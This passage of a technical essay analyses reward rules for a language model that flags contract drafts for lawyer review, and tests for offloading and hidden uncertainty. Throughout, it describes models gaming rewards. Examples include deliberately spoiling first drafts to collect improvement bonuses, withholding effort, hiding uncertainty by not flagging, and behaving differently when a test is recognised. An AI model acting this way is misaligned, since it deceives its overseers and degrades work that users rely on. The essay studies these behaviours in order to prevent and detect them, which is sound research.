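A developer could fix the draft's share of the credit with an algorithm like Q-learning. It would credit the lawyer's text with the lawyer's score, so the model's wrong draft would earn nothing from that score.

Q-learning doesn't change the incentive to flag, because flagging is itself an action the model chooses, and nobody replaces it. When the model flags a draft, the software sends it to the lawyer, and a good score follows. Q-learning would correctly estimate the value of flagging as q − c and the value of submitting as p, so the break-even point would still be p = q − c.

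Langlois and Everitt point out that if the designer records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, the change becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning takes it into account. A flag is likewise a recorded choice, and the review is the environment's response to it.

The same applies to the draft if the software records it as an action. If the model can either flag or submit a draft, the draft's value is the larger of q − c and p. At a charge of 0.20, drafts with p = 0.10 and p = 0.60 both have a value of 0.75, so Q-learning does not favor the better one.

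If the software records only the lawyer's text, it learns nothing about the drafts she replaced. The proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to carry out every action in every situation repeatedly, and a lawyer who rewrites all flagged drafts prevents that. Scoring those drafts before she edits them would supply the missing information. The proof also assumes that the software can keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation, which is possible for small problems but not for a language model.

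### What happened when a safety layer changed the action

Krasowski and colleagues compared their four records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady against random disturbances. A safety layer checked every action and replaced unsafe ones with either a random safe action or the nearest safe one. The researchers used four algorithms, one in two versions, and trained each version ten times with each record. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the drone.

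On the drone, learning from the original action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over the algorithms. This held for both ways of changing the action. This method also gave a higher average reward than training the same algorithms without a safety layer.

The pendulum results were closer. One algorithm was PPO, which, like GRPO, expects to learn from actions that the current policy chose. In 30 test episodes with the version of PPO that picks from a fixed list of actions, and a safety layer that moved unsafe actions to the nearest safe one, the average rewards were as follows (0 is the best possible):

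| What the software learned from | Average reward | Share of actions the safety layer changed |
|---|---|---|
| The original action | −0.15 | 3% |
| The original action, with a penalty | −0.14 | 0% |
| The executed action | −0.52 | 28% |
| Both | −0.09 | 0% |

The penalty made almost no difference here, and learning from both records did slightly better. The clearest result is that training on the executed action worked poorly. PPO is designed for training data that comes from the current policy, and an action supplied by a safety layer does not. A developer who put a lawyer's text into a GRPO update as if the model had written it could run into the same problem. Training the model to imitate the lawyer's text in a separate supervised step avoids it.

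How much the safety layer changed the action also mattered. On the drone, learning from the executed action helped when the layer moved an action to the nearest safe one, but hurt when it substituted a random one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because the policy was less likely to have chosen the random action itself. A lawyer's correction of one figure is closer to the nearest safe action, and a rewrite of the whole answer is closer to the random one.

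The penalty's success carries over only partly to language models. As in the driving experiments, the learner couldn't hide a mistake from its supervisor. The penalty also applied only to actions that had failed the safety check, whereas a flag doesn't show that the draft was wrong. If the review charge lowers the score of the draft tokens, a correct draft loses reward when the model flags it unnecessarily. The charge should therefore apply only to the tokens that express the flag.

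### When a person decides to step in

A safety layer takes over according to a fixed rule, but people take over for their own reasons, so a method that learns from human takeovers has to assume something about those reasons. RLIF, a robotics method by Luo and colleagues, gives negative reward for what the robot did just before a takeover. It assumes that the person stepped in because the robot was acting badly, but not that the person's own actions were good.

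Teegavarapu and colleagues' data doesn't fit a simple version of that assumption. The robot's latest action was about as good before a takeover as at other times. People tended to step in after the robot had made little progress for a while, so the mistake could have happened many steps earlier. A model based on recent progress predicted takeovers better than one based on the latest action, but neither explains people's decisions well. Only 17.5% of the takeovers predicted by the first model actually happened, compared with 11.4% for the second.

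Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, a method that adds a bonus to the estimated value of the steps where a person was in control of the robot. They assume that people's actions provide useful guidance even when they aren't the best available. The danger is that the robot will learn to get into trouble so that someone takes over and it receives the bonus.

Suppose the robot jams a peg and the person takes over. The person's next action has a value of 0.40 for the task, the bonus is 0.30, and later rewards count for 0.9 of their value. If a single estimate combines the task value and the bonus, the person's action is worth 0.70, and jamming the peg is worth 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. A careful action worth 0.50 then looks worse than jamming.

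Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates. The first uses only the task reward. The second guides the policy, and it adds the bonus to the current step but uses the first estimate for the value of all later steps. Jamming the peg is then worth 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, which is less than the careful action is worth. In simulated tests, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable as the researchers raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew.

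In tests on a real robot, Q-OIL packed a bottle into a bag in 15 of 30 attempts, while the same approach without the bonus never succeeded. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten tests and the version without the bonus in three. Rewarding takeovers can therefore speed up learning if the behaviour that provoked them doesn't get the bonus.

That safeguard wouldn't stop a language model from offloading, because it keeps only the bonus away from earlier steps. Those steps still receive the ordinary task reward. The 0.95 that a flag with no penalty earns under full credit is task reward, so both estimates would include it. If the developer also counted the flag as part of the takeover, the bonus would directly reward every flag.

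RLIF has the opposite weakness when the model decides which of its drafts to flag for the expert. Its penalty for interventions would then teach the model to hide uncertainty, just as too large a penalty for requesting review would, unless the model also loses reward for submitting wrong answers.

Even a supervisor the learner can't manipulate is inconsistent about when to intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing and asked them to mark when they would intervene. Each operator watched every video five times. The timing of more than half of their interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A penalty on the step just before a takeover will therefore often miss the step that caused the trouble. Li and colleagues blamed a similar delay for the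 car that learned to stay parked.

GAINS still gives the robot a penalty of −1 just before a takeover and a reward of +10 for success, but it changes how the robot learns from them. It estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of one average value. During training, it discards the most optimistic estimates, and when the robot explores, the robot picks the action whose worst outcomes are least bad. Zhang and colleagues report a 22% higher task success rate than RLIF, and up to 43% better recovery from failures.

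Lawyers are also inconsistent. One might strike the remark about order forms from the payment answer while another leaves it, so two identical drafts could get different scores. Estimating a range of outcomes would help the software represent that disagreement. If a model flags its own drafts and nobody grades the unflagged ones, the cautious way of choosing actions is riskier, because submitting a draft without a flag never leads to a bad score.

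## Paying for the difference the review made

Full credit with the right charge teaches the model which questions to flag but gives it no reason to improve the drafts it flags. Draft credit does reward better drafts, but the model then has no reason to flag any. A developer can combine the two by rewarding the model for its draft and adding part of the lawyer's improvement. This is counterfactual credit, because it compares the outcome with what would have happened without the review. The comparison comes from research on teams of learning machines.

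### Difference rewards

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's difference reward as the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) applies the idea to computer networks. In one example, two routers each have a packet to send. Each can use a shared link, whose total cost is the cube of the number of packets on it, or a private link at a cost of 2. One packet alone on the shared link costs 1, so each router prefers that link. If both choose it, the total cost is 8, twice the cost of using the two private links.

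A difference reward penalises each router for the cost its own packet adds. If the other packet is already on the shared link, a second one raises the cost from 1 to 8, so the router's penalty is 7 on that link and 2 on its private link. It takes the private link, and the total cost is 3. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, networks whose routers each minimised the cost of their own traffic had costs up to 32% higher than networks trained with difference rewards.

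Wolpert and Tumer prove that an agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's result. The subtracted term is the result without the agent, which the agent can't change, so any gain has to come from the team's actual result. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives a more general form, in which the designer can subtract any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own move.

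Giving every agent the whole team's reward would also encourage each one to help the team, but the other agents' actions add noise to that reward. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compared this shared reward with a difference reward in a simulation where agents choose which night to visit a bar. In one version, agents with the shared reward took 1,250 simulated weeks to settle on the best pattern, five times as long as agents with the difference reward.

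*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) describes two practical drawbacks of difference rewards. Estimating what would have happened without the agent's action usually takes an extra simulation, and someone has to choose the default action that replaces it. The paper's method, COMA, trains a network to estimate the value of every combination of actions. It then takes the estimated value of the actions chosen and subtracts the average value of the agent's options, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one.

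For a flag, the obvious default action is to submit the same draft without one. The difference reward is then z − C − y for flagging and zero for submitting. COMA's version needs no default, because it compares each action with the average value of the model's possible actions, weighted by how often the model takes each one. Suppose the draft has p = 0.60, so that flagging is worth 0.75 and submitting 0.60, and the model flags such drafts a quarter of the time. The weighted average is 0.6375, so flagging has an advantage of 0.1125 and submitting has one of −0.0375.

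### Crediting one language model in a pair

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, brought difference rewards to pairs of language models. A "Thinker" writes out some reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a "Solver" reads it and gives the answer. In their method, CCPO, the Solver also answers the problem without seeing the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is

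score of the pair − score of the Solver alone.

If the Solver gets the problem right either way, this difference is zero, so a Thinker that contributes nothing earns no credit for the Solver's work. This removes one cause of the laziness that Zhang and colleagues observed in their planner and reasoner.

The paper compares CCPO with a shared reward in 33 combinations of models, training algorithms and test sets. CCPO scored higher in 20, lower in 10 and the same in 3. With GRPO, all four base models improved on MATH500, the test set closest to the training problems, by between 1.0 and 2.2 percentage points. The gains were less consistent in other combinations. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on AMC23, a difference of five problems out of 40. With a different training algorithm, Olmo3 7B fell from 87.0% to 84.4% on MATH500. Li and colleagues note that the shared reward is especially competitive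 when the Solver can already answer many of the problems alone.

They ran each version once, and CCPO used more computing because of the extra Solver attempts, so many of these differences could be due to chance or the additional computing. When they removed the Thinker from three trained pairs, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, which shows that the Solver was using the Thinker's messages. They didn't run the same check on pairs trained with a shared reward, so the result doesn't show that CCPO made the Thinker less lazy.

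### The rule for a flagged draft

In CCPO, the Thinker can't affect the baseline score, because the Solver produces the baseline answer without reading the Thinker's message. But in the contract example, the baseline is a draft the model wrote itself. If the whole attempt earned z − y − C, the model could raise its reward by writing a worse draft.

The developer can prevent this by paying for the draft as well and crediting the model with only a share, s, of the net improvement:

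- A submitted draft earns y.
- A flagged draft earns y + s(z − y − C).

The second line equals (1 − s)y + s(z − C), a weighted average of two rules already discussed. At s = 0 it is draft credit with no charge, and at s = 1 it is full credit with the real review cost as the charge.

To see what the rule teaches, assume that the lawyer does equally well with any draft, every review costs C, and someone scores every draft correctly. Submitting then earns p on average, and flagging earns

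p + s(q − p − C).

Flagging is better when s(q − p − C) is above zero. For any positive s, this means p < q − C, which is exactly when the firm wants a review. The share s changes how much the model gains from a good decision but not the break-even point.

The share does change the reward for effort. On a flagged draft, raising p by 0.10 raises the expected reward by 0.10 × (1 − s). With s = 0.3, the model keeps 70% of the reward for a better draft, even though the lawyer will correct the draft. With s = 1, it keeps none, and with s above 1, a better draft lowers the expected reward.

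The table gives the expected reward for two drafts at three values of s, with q = 0.95 and C = 0.20. A spoiled draft is one that is certain to be wrong.

| What the model does | s = 0.3 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a draft with p = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Flags that draft | 0.435 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| Submits a draft with p = 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Flags that draft | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
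| Spoils either draft and flags it | 0.225 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

At s = 0.3, the model does best by flagging the weak draft, submitting the strong one and spoiling neither. At s = 1.5, it does best by spoiling both. Submitting a draft that is certain to be right earns 1, but a worthless draft that the lawyer rewrites earns 1.125. The worthless draft earns more whenever s is above 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

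If software flags every draft whose stated confidence is below 75%, the rule also removes the incentive to misstate confidence to cross that threshold. At p = 0.85, claiming 70% lowers the expected reward from 0.85 to 0.82. At p = 0.60, claiming 80% lowers it from 0.645 to 0.60. The rule doesn't make the stated confidence precise, because claiming 30% or 60% leads to the same review and the same reward.

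The rule also changes what the model learns from a group of eight attempts under GRPO. The table uses the same group as before, in which the model flags one right draft and one wrong one.

| Attempts | Advantage under full credit, charge 0.20 | Advantage under counterfactual credit, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right draft, flagged | +0.313 | +0.531 |
| 1 wrong draft, flagged | +0.313 | −0.169 |
| 2 right drafts, submitted | +0.563 | +0.606 |
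| 4 wrong drafts, submitted | −0.438 | −0.394 |

Under counterfactual credit, training makes the wrong flagged draft less likely, and the developer doesn't have to score the draft and the flag separately. The wrong draft is still penalized less when the model flags it than when the model submits it unflagged, so the model still has a reason to flag.

The rule can reward too much effort on hard questions, as can a reward split between the draft and the flag. Suppose long reasoning costs 0.20 and raises p from 0.30 to 0.80. A quick draft with a review is worth 0.75 to the firm, while long reasoning without a review is worth 0.60. But at s = 0.3, the model's reward is 0.435 for the quick draft and 0.60 for the long reasoning, so it learns to do the extra work. The model's best choice matches the firm's only when s is above two thirds.

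All of this is derived from theory, and nobody appears to have trained a language model with this rule and a human expert, so we don't know how well it works in practice. The Solver's reward in CCPO is similar in that it combines the pair's score with the score of the Solver's unaided answer. But the Solver can't choose whether to get help, and its unaided answer is a separate attempt, so the CCPO experiments don't test the flagging decision.

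### Experiments that paid for improvement

Researchers have tested the danger of rewarding improvement by studying self-correction, where a model writes a first answer and then revises it without an expert.

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look at a chart and write code that redraws it. Software runs the code and shows the model the result, and the model then revises the code. The researchers compared several rewards for training the model on its first and revised code together. Scores are out of 100.

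| Reward | First draft | Revision | Share of charts improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the revision | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| The same, plus a bonus for any improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| The same, plus the bonus and half the first draft's score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

The bonus was only 0.1, while the revision's score ranged from 0 to 1. The model learned to write very poor first drafts, and the share that ran without an error fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. The revisions were about as good as before, so a developer who checked only the final output would have seen nothing wrong.

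Under the counterfactual rule, rewarding only the revision is like setting s to 1. The first draft earns nothing directly, so a small bonus was enough to make spoiling it worthwhile, which is a good reason to keep s well below 1. First drafts recovered when half their score was added to the reward, which gives the two scores the same relative weights as s = 2/3. But the model also mostly stopped improving its work, and in 55.6% of cases it repeated its first code. Tang and colleagues explain that when the model changed a working first draft, it was on average more likely to make it worse than better, a problem that a lawyer with q = 0.95 doesn't have.

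Unlike the counterfactual rule, their bonus was also the same size for any improvement, however small. A model could lower its first draft's score by 0.02, lose 0.01 in reward and gain a bonus of 0.1. Making the bonus proportional to the improvement removes this incentive as long as s is below 1.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, varied the weights more widely. Their reward for two attempts at a programming problem, with scores r₁ and r₂, was

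(r₂ − r₁) + γr₁.

The setting γ controls how much of the first score the model keeps. At γ = 0, the reward is the improvement alone, and training often increased the improvement by lowering the first score. At γ = 1, only the second attempt counts, and the model didn't learn to correct itself.

They chose γ = 0.5, which still subtracts half the first score. This gives the same relative weights as s = 2, so the calculation above would predict spoiled drafts. Yet with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 45.0% of first attempts were right, close to the 46.4% for a version that trained only the second attempt. This is probably because the second attempt was built on the first. Before this training, the small model changed almost nothing in 93% of the cases where its second attempt was wrong, so a spoiled first attempt would probably have led to a spoiled second one. This protection is missing when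 a lawyer can rewrite the answer from scratch, because the final answer doesn't have to build on the draft.

Cho and colleagues also tried γ = 2, which gives both attempts equal weight, like s = 0.5, and training became unstable. They suggest this happened because the reward didn't indicate which of the two attempts had earned it. Their models were small and nobody reviewed the output, but the result suggests that a value of s can create the right incentives and still make training unstable.

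A developer can avoid the problem by applying the reward for improvement only to the second attempt. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second attempt, with α ideally above 1. According to Cho and colleagues, the method scores each attempt separately, so the bonus doesn't directly encourage a bad first attempt. An early stage of training also keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. When Cho and colleagues tried this constraint on their small models, training collapsed.

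The contract firm could do the same by splitting the reward, giving y to the draft tokens and s(z − y − C) to the flag tokens. This would largely remove the danger of setting s above 1. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that, in its own software, a reward for correcting flawed first answers led to what looked like deliberate damage to those answers. First-answer accuracy must now be at least as high as in comparison runs at the same stage of training.

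### Choosing the credited share

A low s protects the reward for good drafts but makes the reward for flagging harder to learn from. At p = 0.60, a review is worth 0.15 to the firm, and flagging raises the model's reward by 0.15s. With s = 0.01, that is 0.0015 per draft, while the draft's own score varies between 0 and 1 from one attempt to the next.

The table shows the trade-off at p = 0.60. The third column gives roughly how many drafts of each kind, flagged and submitted, are needed for the extra reward to reach twice its standard error. This estimate assumes that the lawyer's errors are independent of the model's. The last column shows where the break-even point, which should be 0.75, would fall if graders marked flagged drafts 0.05 too low on average.

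| Credited share s | Extra reward for flagging | Drafts of each kind needed | Reward kept for a better flagged draft | Break-even point with biased grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 7,700 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 700 | 70% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 220 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 80 | 20% | 0.74 |

At s = 0.01, the value in the third column would be more than 800,000. Random noise eventually averages out, but a consistent grading bias doesn't. At s = 0.1, if graders were slightly too hard on flagged drafts, the model would still submit most of the answers the firm wants reviewed.

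These figures support a share somewhere in the middle. If the firm mainly wants accurate flags and has no plans for the model to take over harder questions, it loses little by setting the share at 0.8. If it wants the model to keep learning from flagged questions and has careful graders, 0.3 may be low enough to preserve most of the reward for effort. The evidence doesn't support a more exact recommendation, so a developer would have to compare a few values in short training runs.

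A small share is easier to use when all the attempts in a group start from the same draft. In one stage of their training, Tang and colleagues generated one first draft, had the model revise it eight times, and updated the model only on the revisions. The contract firm could likewise take one draft and sample several decisions about whether to flag it. Every attempt in the group would then have the same y, which cancels out when the software subtracts the group's average. This leaves s(z − y − C) for flagging and zero for submitting. The lawyer would also need to correct the draft only once. However, draft writing would need its own training step, with y as the reward.

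The form of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation is a poor fit for this method. If only one of the eight attempts flags the shared draft, its advantage has the same size whatever s is. The gain from flagging a wrong draft is also meant to be three times the loss from flagging a right one, but the division makes them equal.

### Scoring the draft before anyone edits it

Calculating counterfactual credit requires both y and z for every flagged draft, but most review systems record only the final text. When a flagged answer ends up right, the final text doesn't show whether the lawyer corrected a wrong draft or used 0.20 worth of time approving a right one. Zhang proves more generally that, without further assumptions, a log of the text, the action and the outcome may not be enough to determine even whether the action helped or hurt.

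To compare two actions fairly, Zhang's survey requires both to start from the same state and the same rules to apply afterwards. This is easier for a contract draft than for an agent that has already changed files or sent messages, because the software can save the draft exactly as it was. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. The software saves the draft when the model flags it, before the lawyer opens it.
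2. A second lawyer scores the saved draft. She sees a mixture of flagged and submitted drafts and doesn't know which is which.
3. The first lawyer corrects the flagged draft.
4. A grader who didn't write the correction scores it by the same standard.
5. The software computes y + s(z − y − C).

Software can do the scoring when the training questions have known answers. Otherwise, the firm also has to pay for the second lawyer's time, which can cost more than the review itself. The firm could have her score only a random sample of drafts and use an automatic grader for the rest. Zhang treats scores from such graders as stand-ins for the real effect unless someone has checked them against it, so the firm should compare the automatic scores with hers.

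The firm can also measure y by leaving a random share of flagged drafts uncorrected and waiting to see whether they were right. This is safe only when an error does no harm or someone will catch it later, as with internal summaries that a colleague checks before anyone relies on them. It would be unacceptable for advice on a liability cap.

Random omission can even replace the double scoring. If the firm leaves a share 1 − s of flagged drafts uncorrected, it can pay y for those and z − C for the rest. The average reward is then

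(1 − s)p + s(q − C),

which is the counterfactual rule. With s = 0.8, for example, the lawyer would skip one flagged draft in five. The skipped drafts must be a random choice that the model can't predict, or it will learn to write good drafts only when nobody is going to correct them.

If the firm can safely skip only 5% of flagged drafts but wants s = 0.3, it has to give the skipped drafts more weight. The reward would be 14y for an uncorrected draft and about 0.32(z − C) for a corrected one. The average reward is still right, but the large rewards on a few drafts add a lot of noise, as random audits of submitted answers do.

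### Errors in the scores

A grader who has read the lawyer's version may judge the draft more harshly, because the corrections make its faults easier to see. Suppose this lowers the score of flagged drafts by 0.05. At p = 0.65 and s = 0.3, flagging should raise the reward by 0.03, but the harsher grading lowers it by 0.035. The model then learns to submit drafts without flagging them, even when the firm wants them reviewed. Scoring the draft before the lawyer corrects it prevents this. To measure the remaining noise, the firm can have a grader unknowingly score the same draft twice, much as Zhang recommends repeating identical runs to see how much the results vary.

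A lawyer who scores her own corrections causes the opposite error. If she is right 95% of the time but always gives her corrections full marks, the average z rises from 0.95 to 1 and the break-even point rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Unlike the bias against flagged drafts, this error has the same effect at every value of s.

The problem is worse when lawyers differ in skill. Suppose a colleague is right only 80% of the time. His review is worth paying for only below p = 0.60, but if he marks his own work as always right, the model learns to flag anything below 0.80. If the work were scored independently and cases were assigned at random to the two lawyers, the model would learn a single break-even point of 0.675, which is correct on average if it has no information about who will do the review.

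The firm could reduce the noise by replacing each z with the reviewer's average score, but this would hide the cases where nobody does well. The better lawyer is right only 55% of the time on the badly written clause, but her average of 0.95 would make a flag look worthwhile at p = 0.40, even though the review costs more than it gains. Using a separate average for each kind of question would do less harm.

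An error in C moves the break-even point by the same amount at every s. If the firm sets C at 0.15 when the true cost is 0.20, the model flags everything below 0.80. The draft's score can't correct this error because it doesn't measure the value of the lawyer's time.

Review time can also depend on the draft. In the earlier example, the time needed to correct a draft counted as 0.30 for a careless draft and 0.20 for a decent one, which took extra reasoning counted as 0.05. If the software uses the actual time and s is 0.3, the saving adds only 0.03 to the reward, less than the 0.05 for the reasoning. But the model also receives 70% of any improvement in the draft's score. If the reasoning raises p by 0.10, that adds another 0.07, and the total gain of 0.10 exceeds the 0.05.

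Penalising the model for the lawyer's actual time still favours wrong drafts that look right, but independent scoring limits the damage. If she approves such a draft unchanged, y and z are both 0, so the model gets no credit and a small penalty for her time.

Submitted answers also need scores, which random audits can supply if they catch errors reliably. If missed errors make these scores 0.05 too high, the break-even point falls by 0.05/s. At s = 0.3, it falls from 0.75 to about 0.58.

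Even with accurate scores, the model may not learn the break-even point the rule implies. After You and colleagues fine-tuned models on the decision to consult an expert, the models lost fewer points but became less consistent across conditions in which consulting had the same expected score. In a separate task, the researchers kept the candidate answers fixed and let an external router make the choice, which raised scores by 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. A separate router would also suit counterfactual credit, because it couldn't raise its own reward by spoiling a draft it didn't write. The drafting model would earn y, and the router would earn z − y − C for each flag.

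## Testing a trained model for offloading and hidden uncertainty

The trained model may not behave as the calculation predicts, whichever reward rule the contract firm chooses. This includes the counterfactual rule, which rewards the difference a review made. Four tests can show what the model learned. They require graded questions, a copy of the model from before training, and a way to remove the option of review. As before, the lawyer is right with probability 0.95 and a review costs 0.20, so a review is worthwhile when the model's chance of being right is below 0.75.

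### Running flagged questions without help

In the forced-solo test, the firm takes questions the model flagged, removes the option of review and scores the model's own answers. Suppose the model gets 82% of 200 flagged questions right. Reviewing a question gains 0.13 on average and costs 0.20, so the firm would have done better to review none of them than all of them. The model's chance of being right must have been above the 0.75 threshold on at least 28% of the questions, because the average would only just reach 0.82 if the model were certain to be right on 28% and had a 0.75 chance on the rest.

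The result could still be partly luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an average m over n right-or-wrong scores as √(m(1 − m)/n). Here that is 0.027, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.77 to 0.87, which is entirely above 0.75.

A model may be flagging too many questions even if its average accuracy alone on flagged questions is below 0.75. Suppose questions are spread evenly over every value of p. A model that correctly flags everything below 0.75 would get 37.5% of its flagged questions right alone. A model trained with free full credit, which flags everything below 0.95, would get 47.5% right. Both averages are well below 0.75, but 21% of the second model's flags are unnecessary because they are on questions where p is above 0.75.

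Researchers who study discrimination call this problem infra-marginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. One group of borrowers repays 71% of the time and another 64%, even though both faced the same threshold, because the chances of repayment are distributed differently within each group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) addresses this by estimating the thresholds and the distributions together. A developer has an easier task than a bank, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, while the developer can run the model on the questions it flagged and sort them by difficulty.

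| Type of question | Flagged | Right without help | Net value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 60 | 90% | −0.15 |
| Termination | 60 | 55% | +0.20 |
| Indemnities | 80 | 30% | +0.45 |

In this invented example, the model is offloading the payment questions even though the average is 55.5%. The threshold for review can also differ by question type. Where the lawyer is right only 55% of the time, a review is worthwhile only below 0.35.

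The firm can also sort questions by running the model on each one several times, but it shouldn't use the same runs to sort and to score. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, there is about a 6.5% chance that it will get more than 12 of 16 runs right, and the question would then look too easy to need a review. Using half the runs to sort and the other half to score avoids this. The firm should keep the sampling settings it uses in live work. Miller warns that making a model's answers less random changes what the test measures, since an answer the model gives 60% of the time can become the one it always gives.

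Working alone may also take more computing time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which analyses a junior AI agent that can pass a task to a senior one, raises the threshold by the value of the computing needed to finish the task alone. If finishing a contract answer takes reasoning valued at 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80. A solo score of 0.82 is then only 0.02 above the threshold, which makes it much weaker evidence of offloading.

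A high solo score shows that the firm paid for unneeded reviews, but the cause may be that the model underestimates its own accuracy, not the reward. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated self-estimates from thresholds by telling models how accurate they were on similar cases, then finding the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. If the contract model switches from flagging to answering at 0.75 when given such a figure, its threshold is right and its self-estimate is wrong. If it still flags at 0.90, its threshold is too high.

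This check is imperfect because some models don't rely fully on the probability given in the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, two of the four model families gave their own assessment of an answer about as much weight as that probability. Two other models responded to a supplied probability but hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers when the threshold rose.

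A change in the mix of questions can also raise the score. Suppose a model flags every hard question, where p = 0.40, and mistakenly flags a tenth of the easy ones, where p = 0.95. If half the questions are easy, it gets 45% of its flagged questions right without help. If 95% are easy, it gets 76% right, although its behaviour on each kind of question hasn't changed. Testing every version of the model on the same saved questions removes this effect.

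### Comparing drafts with and without a reviewer

The next test is for withheld effort. The firm has the model answer the same 200 questions twice, once with review available and once without it, and scores all 400 drafts before a lawyer edits them. Suppose 40% of the drafts are right when review is available and 65% when it isn't.

The standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.65 × 0.35/200) ≈ 0.05.

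The gap of 0.25 is more than five standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.34. According to the scale in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

Because both sets of drafts answer the same questions, the firm can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing them question by question. If the model gets 60 questions right only without review and 10 right only with it, the standard error falls to 0.038. Miller recommends this paired comparison, but also warns that related questions provide less information than independent ones. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error. If the firm's 200 questions came from only a few contracts and the standard error grew by the same factor, the gap would be only slightly more than two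 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence.

The firm can create a misleading accuracy gap if it compares only flagged drafts with fresh attempts. Suppose the model gets a certain question right 65% of the time, can often tell when a draft has gone wrong, and flags those drafts. The flagged drafts might be right only 40% of the time, compared with 65% for fresh attempts, even though the model put the same effort into both. The firm should therefore choose the questions before the run and score every draft, flagged or not.

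The forced-solo test needs a similar check of the saved drafts, because it scores a new attempt rather than the draft the model flagged. If the saved drafts were also right 82% of the time, the lawyer wasn't needed. If only 50% were right, the flags were justified, although a second attempt might have cost less than a review.

Prompt wording can also lower accuracy. In a study by You and colleagues, adding a table with the model's confidence and the expected score from consulting an expert lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in one setting. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect. The firm's 25-point gap is well within that range, even though these models had no special training on when to consult.

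The firm should therefore run the same comparison on the model as it was before training. Suppose that model gets 55% right with review available and 65% without, a gap of 0.10. Training then accounts for the other 0.15 of the trained model's 0.25 gap. The standard error of that 0.15 is about 0.07, so 200 questions are barely enough to distinguish it from zero. Miller calculates that, if difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question four times and averaging the scores halves the variance of the overall average. This takes less work than finding more questions.

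Poor calibration can't explain the gap, because the test ignores the flags and uses the same mix of questions in both conditions. A model might still recognise the condition without review as a test and try harder. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The study did not measure whether models notice the difference unprompted or change their behaviour. To make the condition without review look more like ordinary work, the software could reply to a flag that no lawyer is available and ask the model to finish the answer.

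The comparison can miss a model that has lost the skill. If the trained model is right 40% of the time in both conditions but the original model was right 65% of the time, the comparison shows no sign of withheld effort, even though training made the drafts worse. The cars that learned to rely on rescue failed this way when the expert was gone.

### Auditing what the model didn't flag

Neither test can find hidden uncertainty, because the drafts that needed a flag never got one. To find it, the firm has to score a random sample of the answers that went straight to clients. Combined with the forced-solo results, those scores also give the precision and recall of the flags, the two measures that HiL-Bench applies to questions.

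The average accuracy of submitted drafts can also mislead. Suppose p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions and the model submits every draft with p above 0.60. Then 80% of its submitted drafts are right, which is above the 0.75 threshold, but 37.5% of them should have gone to the lawyer because their p was below 0.75. An average below 0.75 proves that some drafts needed review. If the average is higher, some may still have needed it, so the firm has to check each type of question separately. If 65% of drafts of one type are right, auditing about 90 of them gives a standard error of 0.05, which is just enough to distinguish 0.65 from 0.75.

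A model that recognises an artificial audit might flag more carefully than usual. Auditing a random sample of answers the model has already sent reduces this risk, because the selection happens too late to affect how it behaved. The grader should still not know which version of the model produced each answer.

A model can also fail to flag a poor draft because it doesn't know the draft is poor. To check this, the firm can ask for the model's confidence in the normal prompt, where a low figure triggers a review, and again in a prompt that doesn't mention review. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time. If it states 80% in the normal prompt and 60% in the other, the prospect of review has changed its answer. If it states 80% in both, poor calibration is more likely, although training may have changed how it reports confidence everywhere.

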